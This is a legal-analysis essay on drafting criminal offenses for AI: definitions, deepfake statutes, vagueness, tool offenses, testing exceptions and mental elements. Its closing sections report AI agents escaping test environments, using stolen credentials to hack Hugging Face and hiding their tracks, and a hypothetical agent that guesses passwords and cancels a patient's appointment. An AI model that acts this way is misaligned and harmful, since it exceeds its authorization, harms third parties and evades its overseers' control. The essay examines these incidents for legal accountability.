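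In *Fischer*, the Capitol riot case, the catch-all was a separate clause that follows the ban on destroying records and punishes anyone who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes any official proceeding". Chief Justice John Roberts compared it to a zoo sign telling visitors not to pet, feed or yell at the animals "or otherwise disturb them". A visitor who eats lunch in front of a hungry gorilla has not broken that rule. He also thought a broader reading of the clause would make the ban on destroying records redundant.

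Courts do not always read catch-all phrases narrowly. In *Ali v. Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2008), a civil case, five justices gave full effect to the phrase "any other law enforcement officer", although it followed a reference to customs and excise officers. The Australian constitution of 1901 gives the federal parliament power over "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and other like services", and the High Court later held that this included radio and television. Broadcasting resembled the listed services in the relevant way, whereas the fish in *Yates v. United States* (2015) did not resemble a business record.

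A catch-all at the end of a list of technologies is likely to cover a new machine that does the same job as the listed ones, but unlikely to cover a different kind of wrong. The examples should vary enough that their common feature is the one the legislature cares about. If a statute lists "deepfake software, face-swapping apps or other tools", a court could conclude that the statute covers only faces and acquit someone who cloned a voice.

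### Two answers to the deepfake

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images online without the consent of the person shown. It has separate offenses for real images and for "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an intimate depiction of an identifiable person created through "software, machine learning, artificial intelligence, or any other computer-generated or technological means". It must also be indistinguishable from an authentic depiction when a reasonable person views it as a whole.

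The catch-all should cover future image generators, which will almost certainly be software and, if not, will still do what the listed technologies do. A court following *Yates* might exclude a montage made with scissors and glue, since all the examples involve computers, but few people would object. Wyoming's definition of synthetic sexual material has a similar list, ending in "another digital method". That phrase extends the definition beyond "machine learning" for images, but Wyoming did not add it to the self-harm offense.

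The word "indistinguishable" limits the American offense more than the list of technologies does. It excludes cartoons and crude montages. But a publisher could try to get around the law by stamping "AI-generated" across a picture and arguing that no reasonable viewer would take it for real, even though the humiliation may be nearly as great. The courts will have to decide whether such a label counts when a person views the image "as a whole".

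Having separate offenses for real and forged images also creates a problem of proof, because as generators improve, it becomes harder to show which kind an image is. A defendant charged with publishing one kind can suggest that the image might be the other. Prosecutors can charge both offenses, but the jury must still find every element of one of them beyond a reasonable doubt.

Australia avoided this problem in the same field. Its Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024 punishes anyone who uses a "carriage service", such as the internet or a phone network, to transmit sexual material that depicts or appears to depict an adult, knowing that the person does not consent or being reckless about whether they do. The maximum sentence is six years. Under the next subsection, it does not matter whether the material is unaltered or was created or altered using technology. A note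 mentions artificial intelligence and deepfakes as examples.

With this wording, the prosecution need not prove how the picture was made, and raising doubts about that does not help the defendant. The note makes clear to the public that deepfakes count without making "deepfake" an element of the offense. The offense still depends on one technology, the means of transmission, because the federal parliament's power covers communications, so passing printed copies around a school would be a matter for state law.

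The Australian offense gives up some protection for innocent conduct in return. It does not require realism, so it may cover a crude drawing that the American definition excludes. To protect innocent conduct, it relies on the mental element and on exceptions, including one for transmissions that a reasonable person would consider acceptable in the circumstances. An American court might find that exception too vague, and the offense also raises First Amendment objections.

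The table compares the main techniques on the four measures.

| Technique | Notice | Coverage of new means | Risk of catching innocent conduct | Risk of being designed around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a mechanism ("single function of the trigger", "machine learning-based") | Good for experts | Poor | Low at first, higher as the mechanism spreads into ordinary products | High |
| Defining by function (firearm, OECD and EU definition) | Fair, with doubt at the edges | Good | Depends on the rest of the offense | Moderate |
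| Computing-power threshold | Excellent for developers, none for users | Poor | Rises as computing gets cheaper | High |
| List with a catch-all ("digital forgery") | Good for the listed items | Good for similar means | Low if the list is coherent | Low to moderate |
| Making the means irrelevant (Australia) | Good if the harm is clear | Best | Depends on the mental element and exceptions | Low |

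Leaving the technology out suits offenses by users, whose wrong is usually a familiar one committed with a new tool. It does not work for offenses that forbid a developer from building or releasing the system itself. An offense covering "whoever releases a thing that helps people make nerve gas" would include chemistry textbooks, so the drafter has to describe the system somehow. A functional definition seems safest, and the drafter can tie it to the danger, for example by covering "any system that can produce working instructions for a chemical weapon that are not publicly available". The man with the handwritten self-harm script shows why even that definition should use the word "system" and leave out how the system learned.

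## Describing the forbidden act and the harm

After describing the AI system, a drafter has to say what a person must do with it to commit the crime. Criminal codes use three basic patterns. A result offense is complete only when a stated harm occurs, as homicide requires a death. An endangerment offense is complete once the defendant creates a stated risk, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A tool offense punishes making, supplying or holding a thing designed or meant for wrongdoing, such as burglar's tools. The table applies each pattern to an AI agent that erases a hospital's records.

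| Type | What the prosecution must prove | What is easy | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result offense | Releasing the agent caused the loss of the records | The harm, since the records are gone | Other people or programs may have contributed, and there is no crime until the damage is done |
| Endangerment offense | Releasing the agent created a substantial risk of such a loss | No victim is needed, and the firm's own test logs may show the risk | Many lawful products carry some risk, so the law has to say how much is too much |
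| Tool offense | The agent was made for destroying other people's records | Neither harm nor risk needs proof | Most software has lawful uses too |

Causation is usually the hardest element of a result offense to prove. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a heroin user had died with several drugs in his body, and the experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. The Supreme Court refused to apply a longer sentence for cases where death "results" from the drug sold, holding that prosecutors generally have to show that the victim would have lived without that drug. If a depressed teenager who was bullied by classmates injured himself after months of conversations with a chatbot, prosecutors would have to prove that the depression and bullying would not have led him to do so without the chatbot. A legislature can write "contributes to" instead, but then the offense may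 cover almost everyone who dealt with him.

An endangerment offense avoids that problem and lets the state act before the damage occurs, which matters most when the damage would be enormous or irreversible. The difficulty is then in defining "risk".

### Risk judged on real facts

American courts accept "substantial risk" as clear enough for a criminal statute when the jury applies it to what the defendant actually did. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished this from judging the risk of an imagined crime in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), which struck down the "serious potential risk" clause of the gun law in *Wooden*. That law set a fifteen-year minimum for people with three serious convictions, and the clause helped decide which convictions counted. Samuel Johnson had an earlier conviction for possessing a short-barreled shotgun. The judge had to imagine the "ordinary case" of that crime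 and estimate how dangerous it was, regardless of how Johnson had kept or used the gun.

Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion found two uncertainties in this exercise. First, nobody could say what the ordinary case was. In an earlier case on attempted burglary, the majority had pictured a guard or a homeowner confronting the burglar, while the dissenters pictured someone shouting from a window and the burglar running away. Second, it was unclear how much risk was enough, because the clause set the level by comparison with burglary, arson, extortion and crimes using explosives, which differ widely in danger. Scalia thought either uncertainty alone might have been tolerable, but not both.

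The government warned that the ruling would endanger dozens of other laws that use phrases such as "substantial risk" and "grave risk". Scalia answered that almost all of them require judging how risky one defendant's conduct was on one occasion, and that the Court did not generally doubt the constitutionality of such laws.

Two later decisions confirmed how much this matters. *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) concerned a similar clause that made certain convictions grounds for deportation. According to the Court's official summary, reproduced on FindLaw, it had the same two defects. *United States v. Davis* (2019) concerned a clause that added prison time for using a gun in a violent crime. This time the government asked the courts to save the clause by considering what the defendants had actually done. The justices thought Congress might have done well to write the clause that way, as publicdefenders.us'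 *United States v. Davis* recounts, but they refused to rewrite it. Like the clause in *Dimaya*, it covered offenses that "by [their] nature" involved a substantial risk.

Legislatures could easily make the same mistake in AI statutes because regulators often sort AI systems into types. If a statute prohibited releasing "an AI system of a type that presents a serious risk of injury", a judge in a case about a companion chatbot would have to decide whether the typical companion chatbot comforts lonely adults or flirts with children. If the statute instead prohibited releasing an AI system "and thereby creating a substantial risk of serious injury", the question would be whether the particular product created that risk, given its safeguards and the people it was sold to. A longer sentence for crimes committed with "high-risk AI" would raise the same problem as the first statute if the legislature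 defined that category by the danger of its typical member.

Lists of examples can make an offense vaguer. Scalia compared the clause in Johnson's case to a list of colors that includes fire-engine red and navy blue and ends with "colors that otherwise involve shades of red". An offense covering "chatbots, drones, spam filters and other systems presenting a serious risk" would leave readers just as unsure what the examples have in common.

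### Hard to prove, or undefined?

Cincinnati once made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a manner "annoying to persons passing by". The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down in *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971). Justice Potter Stewart reasoned that what annoys some people does not annoy others, so "no standard of conduct is specified at all".

Spitting in a person's face would annoy anyone, as Scalia noted in *Johnson*. But he pointed out that the Court had never upheld a vague law merely because it had a few clear applications. In 1921 it struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, although charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would surely be unjust. By the same reasoning, a legislature could not defend a crime of deploying "harmful AI" by pointing to a chatbot that talks a child into suicide.

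In *United States v. Williams* (2008), by contrast, the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge. The federal statute punishes people who offer material "in a manner that reflects the belief" that it is child pornography, or who intend others to believe so. Michael Williams, who had offered to swap such pictures in an internet chat room, had persuaded an appeals court that the statute was vague. Scalia, again writing for the majority, explained that a statute is vague when it is unclear what fact must be proved, not when that fact is hard to prove. Whether a person held a belief is either true or false, and juries decide such questions every day. Words like "annoying" and "indecent" had failed because they called for subjective judgments with no definition, narrowing context or settled legal meaning to guide them.

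A drafter can test a phrase by imagining two jurors who agree on all the facts, including what the defendant knew. If the offense is releasing a model "knowing that it can write working ransomware", they will also agree on the verdict. If the offense is releasing a "misaligned" model, they can still disagree, because researchers use that word for many kinds of unwanted behavior and have no common measure of it. They may also disagree about whether a risk is "substantial", but that is a disagreement about degree, which the law has long tolerated where the thing being measured is real.

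### Canada's general offense

In June 2022, the Canadian government proposed one of the broadest AI result offenses in its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27. Most of the act regulated "high-impact" systems, but section 39 was a true crime, punishable by prison for individuals and, for companies, by fines of up to C$25 million or five percent of global revenue, whichever was greater.

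Under section 39, a person committed an offense by making an AI system available for use "without lawful excuse", knowing or being reckless about whether its use was "likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm to an individual" or "substantial damage to an individual's property". The offense also required that the use cause such harm or damage. A person also committed an offense by making a system available with intent to defraud the public and to cause someone substantial economic loss, if the loss followed.

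No court ever interpreted the section. The bill was still before a House of Commons committee on January 6, 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had the session of Parliament ended. Government bills that have not passed die when a session ends.

The evaluative words in section 39 are less vague than they look. "Serious" and "substantial" describe harm that has already happened, so the jury would have an injured person or a damaged thing to assess. "Psychological harm" also had a precedent in *R v McCraw* (1991), where the Supreme Court of Canada held that "serious bodily harm" in the law of threats includes psychological injury that substantially interferes with a person's health or well-being.

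"Likely" is a harder word, because the section did not say whether to count one use or all of them. Suppose one conversation in ten million with a chatbot leads to a serious injury. Any single conversation is extremely unlikely to do so. Over 100 million conversations, the expected number of injuries is ten, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 10<sup>−7</sup>)<sup>100,000,000</sup> ≈ 99.995%

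If the risk is added up across all users, a firm that reads its own incident reports would know that its product was likely to cause serious harm to an individual, just as every large car maker does. Only "lawful excuse", which the act left undefined, would then protect a popular and mostly beneficial product. If the risk is measured for each conversation, the offense might not cover a firm whose chatbot badly injures hundreds of people a year, since no single conversation was dangerous enough. The drafter has to choose, for instance by referring to the risk to "a person using the system in a foreseeable way", or by requiring that the risk be unjustifiable, a word that appears in the American definition of recklessness but not in section 39. Requiring an unjustifiable risk lets a jury weigh the number of injuries against the product's benefits and the cost of making it safer.

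Because the harm must be to an individual, the offense would cover an agent's erasure of the hospital's records only if a patient suffered as a result. It would not cover a swindler who used AI to take five dollars each from a million people, because none of them would have had a substantial loss. Fraud law already covers that swindler, as it does nearly everyone in the second branch.

### Tools made for crime

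Holding a tool may not be dangerous in itself, which makes it harder to justify a tool offense as a way of preventing danger. In Johnson v. United States, Justice Clarence Thomas agreed that Johnson should win but would not have struck down the clause at issue. He noted that police had found illegal short-barreled shotguns in a locked cabinet, in the trunk of a car and without a firing pin, and that the danger came from a later, voluntary decision to use the gun. Prosecutors might similarly find it hard to show that a file on a laptop endangers anyone. If the legislature wants to punish people for having the file, the offense has to name possession itself and describe the tool.

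The leading cases on describing a product by its intended use are about drug paraphernalia such as pipes. The village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, required a license to sell any item "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop called Flipside challenged the ordinance as vague before the village had enforced it, and the Supreme Court upheld the ordinance in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). Justice Thurgood Marshall read "designed" as referring to the manufacturer's design. It covered items whose objective features meant they were mainly used with illegal drugs, which excluded an ordinary tobacco pipe. He read "marketed" as referring to what the retailer did on purpose, and Flipside had displayed pipes next to books such as *Marijuana Grower's Guide*.

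Congress later banned interstate schemes to sell drug paraphernalia, which it defined as equipment "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs. In *Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994), the owner of a Des Moines shop that sold bongs, pipes and substances for diluting drugs argued that this definition was vague. The Court upheld the convictions and read even "primarily intended" objectively, as referring to the item's likely use. Prosecutors separately had to prove that the seller knew customers were likely to use the goods with drugs. The statute also listed typical items and evidence for courts to consider, including the instructions, the advertising, the share of the shop's sales that came from such items, and the extent of any lawful uses.

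In Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion, the Court did not decide how the law would apply to an honest merchant who sold only goods such as scales, razor blades and mirrors, which are useful to cocaine dealers and to everyone else.

The same general-purpose AI model can draft a swindler's emails and a school's newsletters. Courts applying tests based on design or primary use would acquit its maker, usually rightly, but these tests depend on the proportion of harmful uses rather than the number. If a chatbot's honest users increase faster than its dishonest ones, the product looks more innocent under these tests each year, even as the number of victims rises.

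Models that somebody has altered are harder to classify than the ones a company sells to everyone:

- **Specialized models.** Offenders take a general image model and train it further on abuse pictures or on photographs of one child. The alteration may be a small add-on file that does nothing by itself. A statute that covers only complete systems would miss the part the offender made.
- **Models without refusals.** A programmer can remove an openly available model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The result serves novelists as well as poisoners, and its maker can truthfully say that it was not designed for any crime. If releasing it is wrong, the reason is the risk, so an endangerment offense fits better.
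- **Instructions.** A paragraph of text can turn a general chatbot into a persistent scammer. The paragraph is arguably the tool, and punishing people for writing it raises free-speech problems that a pipe does not.

A model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers it learned in training, have no visible features like the bowl of a pipe. But the kinds of evidence Congress listed for drug paraphernalia still apply fairly well. Prosecutors could use the model's name and advertising, its training data, the instructions supplied with it, logs of what customers did with it, and expert tests. An AI tool offense could list these kinds of evidence in its text, which would give defendants notice and give police a standard.

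### "Sole purpose" and "abuse of trust"

The *Model Law on Artificial Intelligence and Crime* (Peralta, Velasco and Cassuto, 2025) uses a stricter test than the American paraphernalia statute. It was written for EL PACCTO 2.0, a European Union program on justice and security in Latin America. It is not binding, and countries may adopt all or part of it.

The first sentence of Article 8 punishes anyone who makes, sells, advertises or deals in technologies "with the sole purpose" of committing an offense under the law, or of attempting one. If "sole purpose" describes the technology, a maker can avoid liability by adding a second function, such as a birthday-card feature in a program that clones voices for extortion. If it describes the person, a dealer can argue that his purpose was to make money and that he did not care what buyers did.

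The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) addressed this problem for hacking tools. According to its explanatory report, the drafters feared that covering only devices designed exclusively for crime would make the offense nearly impossible to prove, while covering every device that could be misused would catch lawful products. They settled on devices "designed or adapted primarily" for committing the listed offenses.

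The second sentence of Article 8 omits the word "sole". It punishes designing, providing or marketing an AI system "for the purpose of" committing an offense that targets a victim. A court might read this as a separate, wider rule for AI, with the first sentence applying only to other technologies. It might instead decide that the drafters meant the same limit in both sentences. Under strict construction, the defendant would have a good argument for the narrower reading.

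Article 6 punishes using AI "to abuse the trust of another intentionally and without right". In countries such as France, Colombia and Mexico, "abuse of trust" is an old property crime that consists of misappropriating something the owner has entrusted to the offender. Article 6 is under a heading about fraud, swindling and breach of trust, so a judge there would probably read the phrase that way. This is the settled legal meaning that Scalia mentioned in *Williams*, but it is lost in translation. To an American reader, the phrase would seem to have the same problem as the law in *Coates*, since a husband who has a chatbot write excuses to his wife abuses her trust. A state or country without that property crime should not copy the phrase. The article also ends with a requirement that the offender seek an economic benefit, and it is unclear whether this limits the abuse of trust or only the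 fraud.

Article 4 defines "malicious purposes" as the intentional use of AI "to cause unlawful harm or benefit without right". Whether harm is unlawful depends on some other law, so the phrase adds nothing of its own. None of the offenses in Articles 6 to 8 uses the term "malicious purposes".

Article 7 makes better use of a reference to other law. It punishes using AI to pick out, manipulate or lure victims "with the intention of committing a criminal offense, regardless of the result". "Manipulate" would be dangerously vague on its own, because it could cover advertising and flirting. But the prosecution must also prove that the defendant intended to commit a crime defined elsewhere in the penal code. That intention is a definite fact, though it may be hard to prove.

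### Wyoming's "specifically designed"

One tool offense in force is the self-harm felony in the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 32* (2026), which defines AI as machine learning. The felony covers systems "specifically designed to promote self-harm" and carries up to ten years in prison. A parallel felony covers systems specifically designed to create child pornography or "synthetic sexual material" (realistic fake images of a specific person's intimate parts), if the defendant intends or knows that others will use the systems for child pornography.

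"Specifically designed" is close to the wording in *Hoffman Estates* and should survive a vagueness challenge. The definition of self-harm is looser, since it includes any self-directed behavior that deliberately results in injury or in "the potential of" injury. Read literally, that covers boxing, extreme fasting and climbing without a rope, so an app that coaches amateur boxers is arguably designed to promote self-harm. A court would probably narrow the definition to behavior whose purpose is injury. "Promote" may also need narrowing. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), as the Congressional Research Service explains, the justices avoided a free-speech problem by limiting "encourages or induces" in an immigration statute to intentional solicitation or facilitation of the forbidden acts.

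Both felonies exclude any system that produces the forbidden content "solely as a result of user prompts or inputs", provided that the developer did not mean to promote that content. The legislature evidently wanted to reassure makers of ordinary chatbots, but the scope of the exclusion depends on how courts read "solely". A loose reading would exclude nearly every chatbot, since chatbots write almost everything in response to prompts. A literal reading would exclude few if any, because a chatbot's training and its developer's instructions also shape its answers.

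The exclusion does the most damage to the child-pornography felony. Suppose a man sells an app that undresses people in uploaded photographs, and he knows that some customers upload pictures of children but would prefer that they did not. He has committed the offense, because he knowingly distributed a system designed to create synthetic sexual material and knew that customers would use it for child pornography. But he can reply that the app creates such images only from what users upload and that he never intended to promote them. If the court accepts this reply, the words "or with knowledge" have no effect on the kind of seller they seem meant to catch.

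In the self-harm felony, the exclusion is mostly redundant, because anyone who specifically designs a system to promote self-harm intends to promote it. It is also risky, because courts prefer readings that give every clause some effect. A prosecutor could argue that "specifically designed" must be broader than it looks, or the legislature would not have needed to exclude general chatbots. The drafters could have avoided both problems by omitting the exclusion and stating that a system is not specifically designed for a purpose merely because users can make it serve that purpose.

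### Britain's two image-generator offenses

Parliament chose broader wording in Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 72 forbids making or adapting a thing "for use for creating" child sexual abuse images or for helping someone create them. It also forbids possessing, supplying or offering such a thing. "Thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the section covers the add-on file. The maximum sentence is five years. As of August 2026, the official text still marked the section as not in force and gave no start date, which the government must set by regulation.

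The section does not include the words "solely", "primarily" or "specifically". A maker therefore cannot escape liability by adding an innocent function, because a thing made for two uses is still made for each of them. But the lack of a qualifier also makes it unclear whether the offense covers general image models. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) denies that the offense will criminalize AI developers and describes its target as offenders who optimize models for abuse images, but the section has no such limit. The factsheet also lists only adapting, possessing and supplying a generator as the forbidden acts, while the section forbids making one as well. A developer's best argument is that a model made for creating images in general is not made "for use for" creating abuse images, even if the developer knows that a few people will misuse it. That argument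 is probably right, but it depends on the ordinary meaning of "for".

Section 99, in force since June 29, 2026, covers making or supplying a thing for use as a generator of fake intimate images, such as a nudification app. The test of purpose is whether "a reasonable person (having regard to all the circumstances)" would think that the defendant was making or supplying it for that use. An app maker who calls the product a fashion tool therefore gains little if it is advertised for making such images. The test resembles the objective one in *Posters 'N' Things*, although the British section does not list evidence to consider. The Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, a non-statutory guide for police, in October 2026.

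Defendants under section 99 have a defense if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the thing to make such images without the depicted person's consent. This deals with general-purpose models better than any test of design, because a court can distinguish a company that releases an image model with filters, monitoring and a way to report abuse from one that releases the same model without them. The standard will rise as the technology improves, so the same words can require better filters in 2030 than in 2026, but they also leave a small developer unsure which steps are enough.

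### Exceptions for research and testing

Testers need to check whether an AI system will produce forbidden material, but doing so may itself be a crime. In a House of Lords debate in November 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government acknowledged that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images. Endangerment offenses rarely raise this problem, because a careful test in a closed laboratory endangers no one, but tool offenses do, because testers may need to possess or even build the forbidden tool.

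British ministers can solve this by making regulations that authorize testers and give them a defense. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* described a plan to let technology firms and child-safety charities examine models before release. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that the defense would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images shared without consent, and advice on grooming children. Parliament must approve the regulations in draft, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. The defense has no effect until ministers make them. The image-generator offenses already have exceptions for police work, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the online-safety regulator.

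Wyoming instead exempts institutions. Its two felonies do not apply to genuine activities of schools, universities, museums and public libraries, or to law enforcement, and the self-harm felony also exempts licensed health-care providers. These exemptions are easy to apply, but they leave out the people who do much of the testing, including safety teams inside AI companies and independent researchers. The mental element usually protects them, because a tester who builds a self-harm chatbot to study it and does not release it neither intends nor knows that others will use it to promote self-harm. A researcher who publishes the model so that others can repeat the study has less protection.

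The Budapest Convention's tool offense expressly excludes devices made or held for purposes such as authorized testing or protecting a computer system. Germany's version, adopted in 2007, has no such exception, and security professionals complained to the Constitutional Court that it made their ordinary software illegal. The court rejected the complaints in 2009, after two years of uncertainty, because the offense did not reach the professionals. It covered only programs developed or altered with criminal use in mind, not every program suitable for crime. Article 8 of the Latin American model law has no exception either, and one of its clauses covers any deliberate act meant to alter how a decision-making AI system works, if the act is likely to affect the decision. That clause would cover a bank's own contractor who feeds the bank's loan-approval model misleading applications to find its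 weak points.

The best exception depends on what is being tested. Few people need to generate images of child abuse, and the images can injure real children, so it is reasonable to make testers get permission first. Thousands of people test whether AI agents can break into computers or deceive customers, often several times a day, and no ministry could authorize them one by one. An exception based on purpose works better for those offenses, if the statute lists evidence of that purpose, such as the system owner's permission, secure storage of the tool, and prompt reporting of the findings.

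## Choosing the mental element and who is liable

Only the mental element distinguishes a researcher who builds a forbidden tool to study it from a criminal who builds the same tool to use it. The mental element can also keep an offense valid when its other terms would be too vague on their own. When an AI agent causes the harm, the mental element often determines whether anyone is guilty.

### How a state of mind can rescue loose wording

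In 1943 Sheriff Claude Screws of Baker County, Georgia, and two other officers arrested a Black man named Robert Hall over a stolen tire and beat him to death while he was handcuffed. Federal prosecutors charged them with "willfully" depriving Hall of his constitutional rights. The officers argued that nobody could know what the statute covered, because judges kept finding new rights in the phrase "due process of law".

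In *Screws v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court upheld the statute but ordered a new trial. Justice William O. Douglas's lead opinion read "willfully" to require an intent to take away a right that the Constitution or earlier decisions had already made definite. He reasoned that a person who acts with that intent cannot complain of surprise. The trial judge had not told the first jury about this requirement. The jury at the new trial acquitted.

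In *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), the Supreme Court held a Pennsylvania abortion provision void for vagueness, partly because it lacked such a requirement. The provision obliged doctors performing abortions to try to save the fetus if there was "sufficient reason to believe" that it "may be viable". Doctors disagreed about viability, and one who made an honest mistake in judging it could face prosecution because the law did not require proof of fault.

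Three dissenters in *Screws* identified the limit of Douglas's method. They objected that if nobody can tell what event a statute punishes, requiring a defendant to have caused it "willfully" does not make the statute any clearer. A crime of "knowingly releasing an unsafe AI system" would have the same problem. If "knowingly" applies only to the release, it protects no one, because every developer knows when it releases a product. If it also applies to "unsafe", it adds little, because the statute sets no safety standard for a developer to know.

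Reading the offense to require knowledge that the release was illegal would help with vagueness only if some other law had already defined what was illegal, as court decisions had for some of the rights in *Screws*. A drafter could meet that condition by punishing anyone who releases a system "knowing that it fails" a published safety requirement. The Supreme Court accepted a similar combination in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), where proof of knowledge helped answer a vagueness objection to the law on chemical variants of banned drugs.

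### What courts add when the text is silent

Drafters often omit the mental element, or put "knowingly" at the start of a long sentence without showing which elements it applies to. American courts then presume that the prosecution must prove a guilty state of mind for each element that separates wrongful from innocent conduct.

The leading recent case concerned two doctors, Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn, who had each received more than twenty years in prison for prescribing opioids. Federal law forbids knowingly or intentionally distributing such drugs "except as authorized". A regulation authorizes prescriptions that a doctor issues for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice. Both men knew they were writing prescriptions, but they said they believed the prescriptions were proper.

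In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), all nine justices ruled for the doctors. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for six of them, held that once a defendant produces evidence that he was authorized, the prosecution must prove he knew or intended that his conduct was unauthorized. Breyer rejected the government's proposed test, which asked whether the doctor made an objectively reasonable effort in good faith, because it would make guilt depend on the mind of a hypothetical reasonable doctor. He also thought the regulation's general wording made proof of knowledge more important. But he noted that the more unreasonable a doctor's claimed belief was, the more likely a jury would be to find that the doctor knew the conduct was unauthorized.

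If a statute punished "whoever makes available an AI agent that enters a computer without authorization" and didn't specify a mental element, a federal court would very probably require proof that the developer knew the agent would enter without authorization. Releasing an agent is innocent, and the unauthorized entry makes the conduct wrongful. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court likewise required proof that the owner of a rifle knew it could fire automatically, relying partly on the long tradition of lawful gun ownership and on the ten-year maximum sentence.

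The Supreme Court had required less of prosecutors in *United States v. Freed* (1971), a case about hand grenades. They did not have to prove that the defendants knew their grenades were unregistered, because hardly anyone would be surprised to learn that having a grenade is not an innocent act. An AI agent that books restaurants is much more like the rifle, but a model trained to design nerve agents is more like the grenade.

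A legislature that wants a lower standard has to say so in the statute. Congress did so in the Clean Water Act, which makes it a crime to discharge oil negligently. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of an Alaskan railroad supervisor after a backhoe operator on his project struck a pipeline. The supervisor was at home at the time, but he received six months in prison. A crime of negligently releasing an AI agent would be unusual, but the Clean Water Act offers a precedent.

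### One release, five mental elements

The choice of mental element affects both who is guilty and which evidence matters. Suppose a start-up sells an agent that handles online errands. In four of 2,000 test errands, the agent guessed a password when it met a login page it could not get past. An engineer reported this, and the firm added a filter that halved the rate to one errand in a thousand. Customers now run a million errands a month, so the firm should expect about a thousand break-ins in that time.

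One customer asks the agent to get him an earlier heart scan. The agent guesses a receptionist's password, cancels another patient's scan and gives him the slot. That patient has a heart attack while waiting for a new date. The table shows how the start-up would fare if charged with releasing an agent that causes serious injury by breaking into a computer.

| Mental element | Evidence about the firm | Likely result |
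|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A message showing that the firm wanted other people's appointments canceled | Acquittal, since no such message is likely to exist |
| Knowledge | The failure rate multiplied by the number of errands | Proof that the firm knew of the break-ins, but probably not of the injury |
| Recklessness | The engineer's report, the reply and the decision to sell | A real contest over whether the remaining risk was justifiable |
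| Negligence | Expert testimony about the tests and filters that competent firms use | Conviction is possible even if nobody at the firm noticed the problem |
| Strict liability | Logs connecting the agent to the canceled appointment | Conviction of careful and careless firms alike |

In every case, the prosecution must also prove that the woman would not have had the heart attack if she had kept her appointment.

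The firm knew that its agent would break into some computers, but it did not know which ones, or that anyone's health depended on them. The drafter has to choose a mental element for each part of the offense. "Knowing that the agent will enter computers without authorization, and being reckless about whether serious injury results" would give the prosecution a fair chance, while "knowingly causes serious injury" would probably lead to an acquittal. Even in the first version, the drafter needs to specify whether to measure the firm's knowledge across all errands or one at a time. The word "likely" caused the same problem in Canada's section 39.

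Recklessness fits the wrong best because it covers a firm that saw the danger and went ahead, but it can also favor firms that don't test. The engineer's report is the best evidence against the start-up. A competitor that never tested its agent would have no such report and could truthfully say that it was unaware of the risk. Courts treat willful blindness as knowledge, but in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) the Supreme Court limited this to people who believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. A firm that was merely careless may not have believed that the risk was highly probable. An offense of reckless release therefore works better alongside a separate duty to test.

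Just Security's guide describes a case with much stronger evidence. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. People had repeatedly warned her about the dogs, which had been out of control or threatened someone in about thirty incidents. She kept walking them unmuzzled until they killed a neighbor. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that murder without intent to kill requires awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life. According to the guide, an AI developer would face real criminal risk only on comparable facts, such as repeated and credible warnings about a specific, serious harm and a refusal to adopt feasible safeguards.

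In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, also urged caution, saying that developers who build "neutral tools" without criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for someone else's misuse. He was speaking about digital assets, and a later administration could take another view.

The customer in the heart-scan case is innocent unless he watched the agent guess the password and let it continue. A deployer, such as a travel company that builds the agent into its website, may learn of break-ins from complaints that the developer never sees. A developer that runs the agent on its own servers can read the logs and shut the agent down, but one that publishes the model for anyone to download can usually do neither, so its guilt depends almost entirely on what it knew at release. If the offense punishes "continuing to make available",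 it covers a developer that keeps running the agent after the warnings arrive, but may have little effect on one that has already published the model.

### Agents that did what nobody intended

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had escaped its test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, recounts that the system was looking for information it needed to complete a task. Anthropic then said that its own models had hacked into three organizations during testing. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents were involved in the Hugging Face incident and that they tried to take data and hide their tracks.

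More incidents followed, including one in which OpenAI's agents accessed an Australian government health website. Paul Ohm, the Georgetown professor who defends narrow statutes, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would make them read "like a criminal indictment". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Derek Johnson, 2026) quotes the remark and explains why the CFAA still does not clearly apply. The table applies the CFAA's requirements to the Hugging Face incident.

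| Requirement | Who meets it |
|---|---|
| A person or company as defendant | OpenAI and its employees, but not the agents |
| Access to someone else's computer | Arguably OpenAI, which set the agents running, as Morris did his worm |
| No authorization | Met, since the agents used stolen credentials |
| Intent to gain that access | Nobody, on the public accounts |
| Awareness of the facts that made the access unauthorized | Nobody, unless an employee was watching and let it continue |
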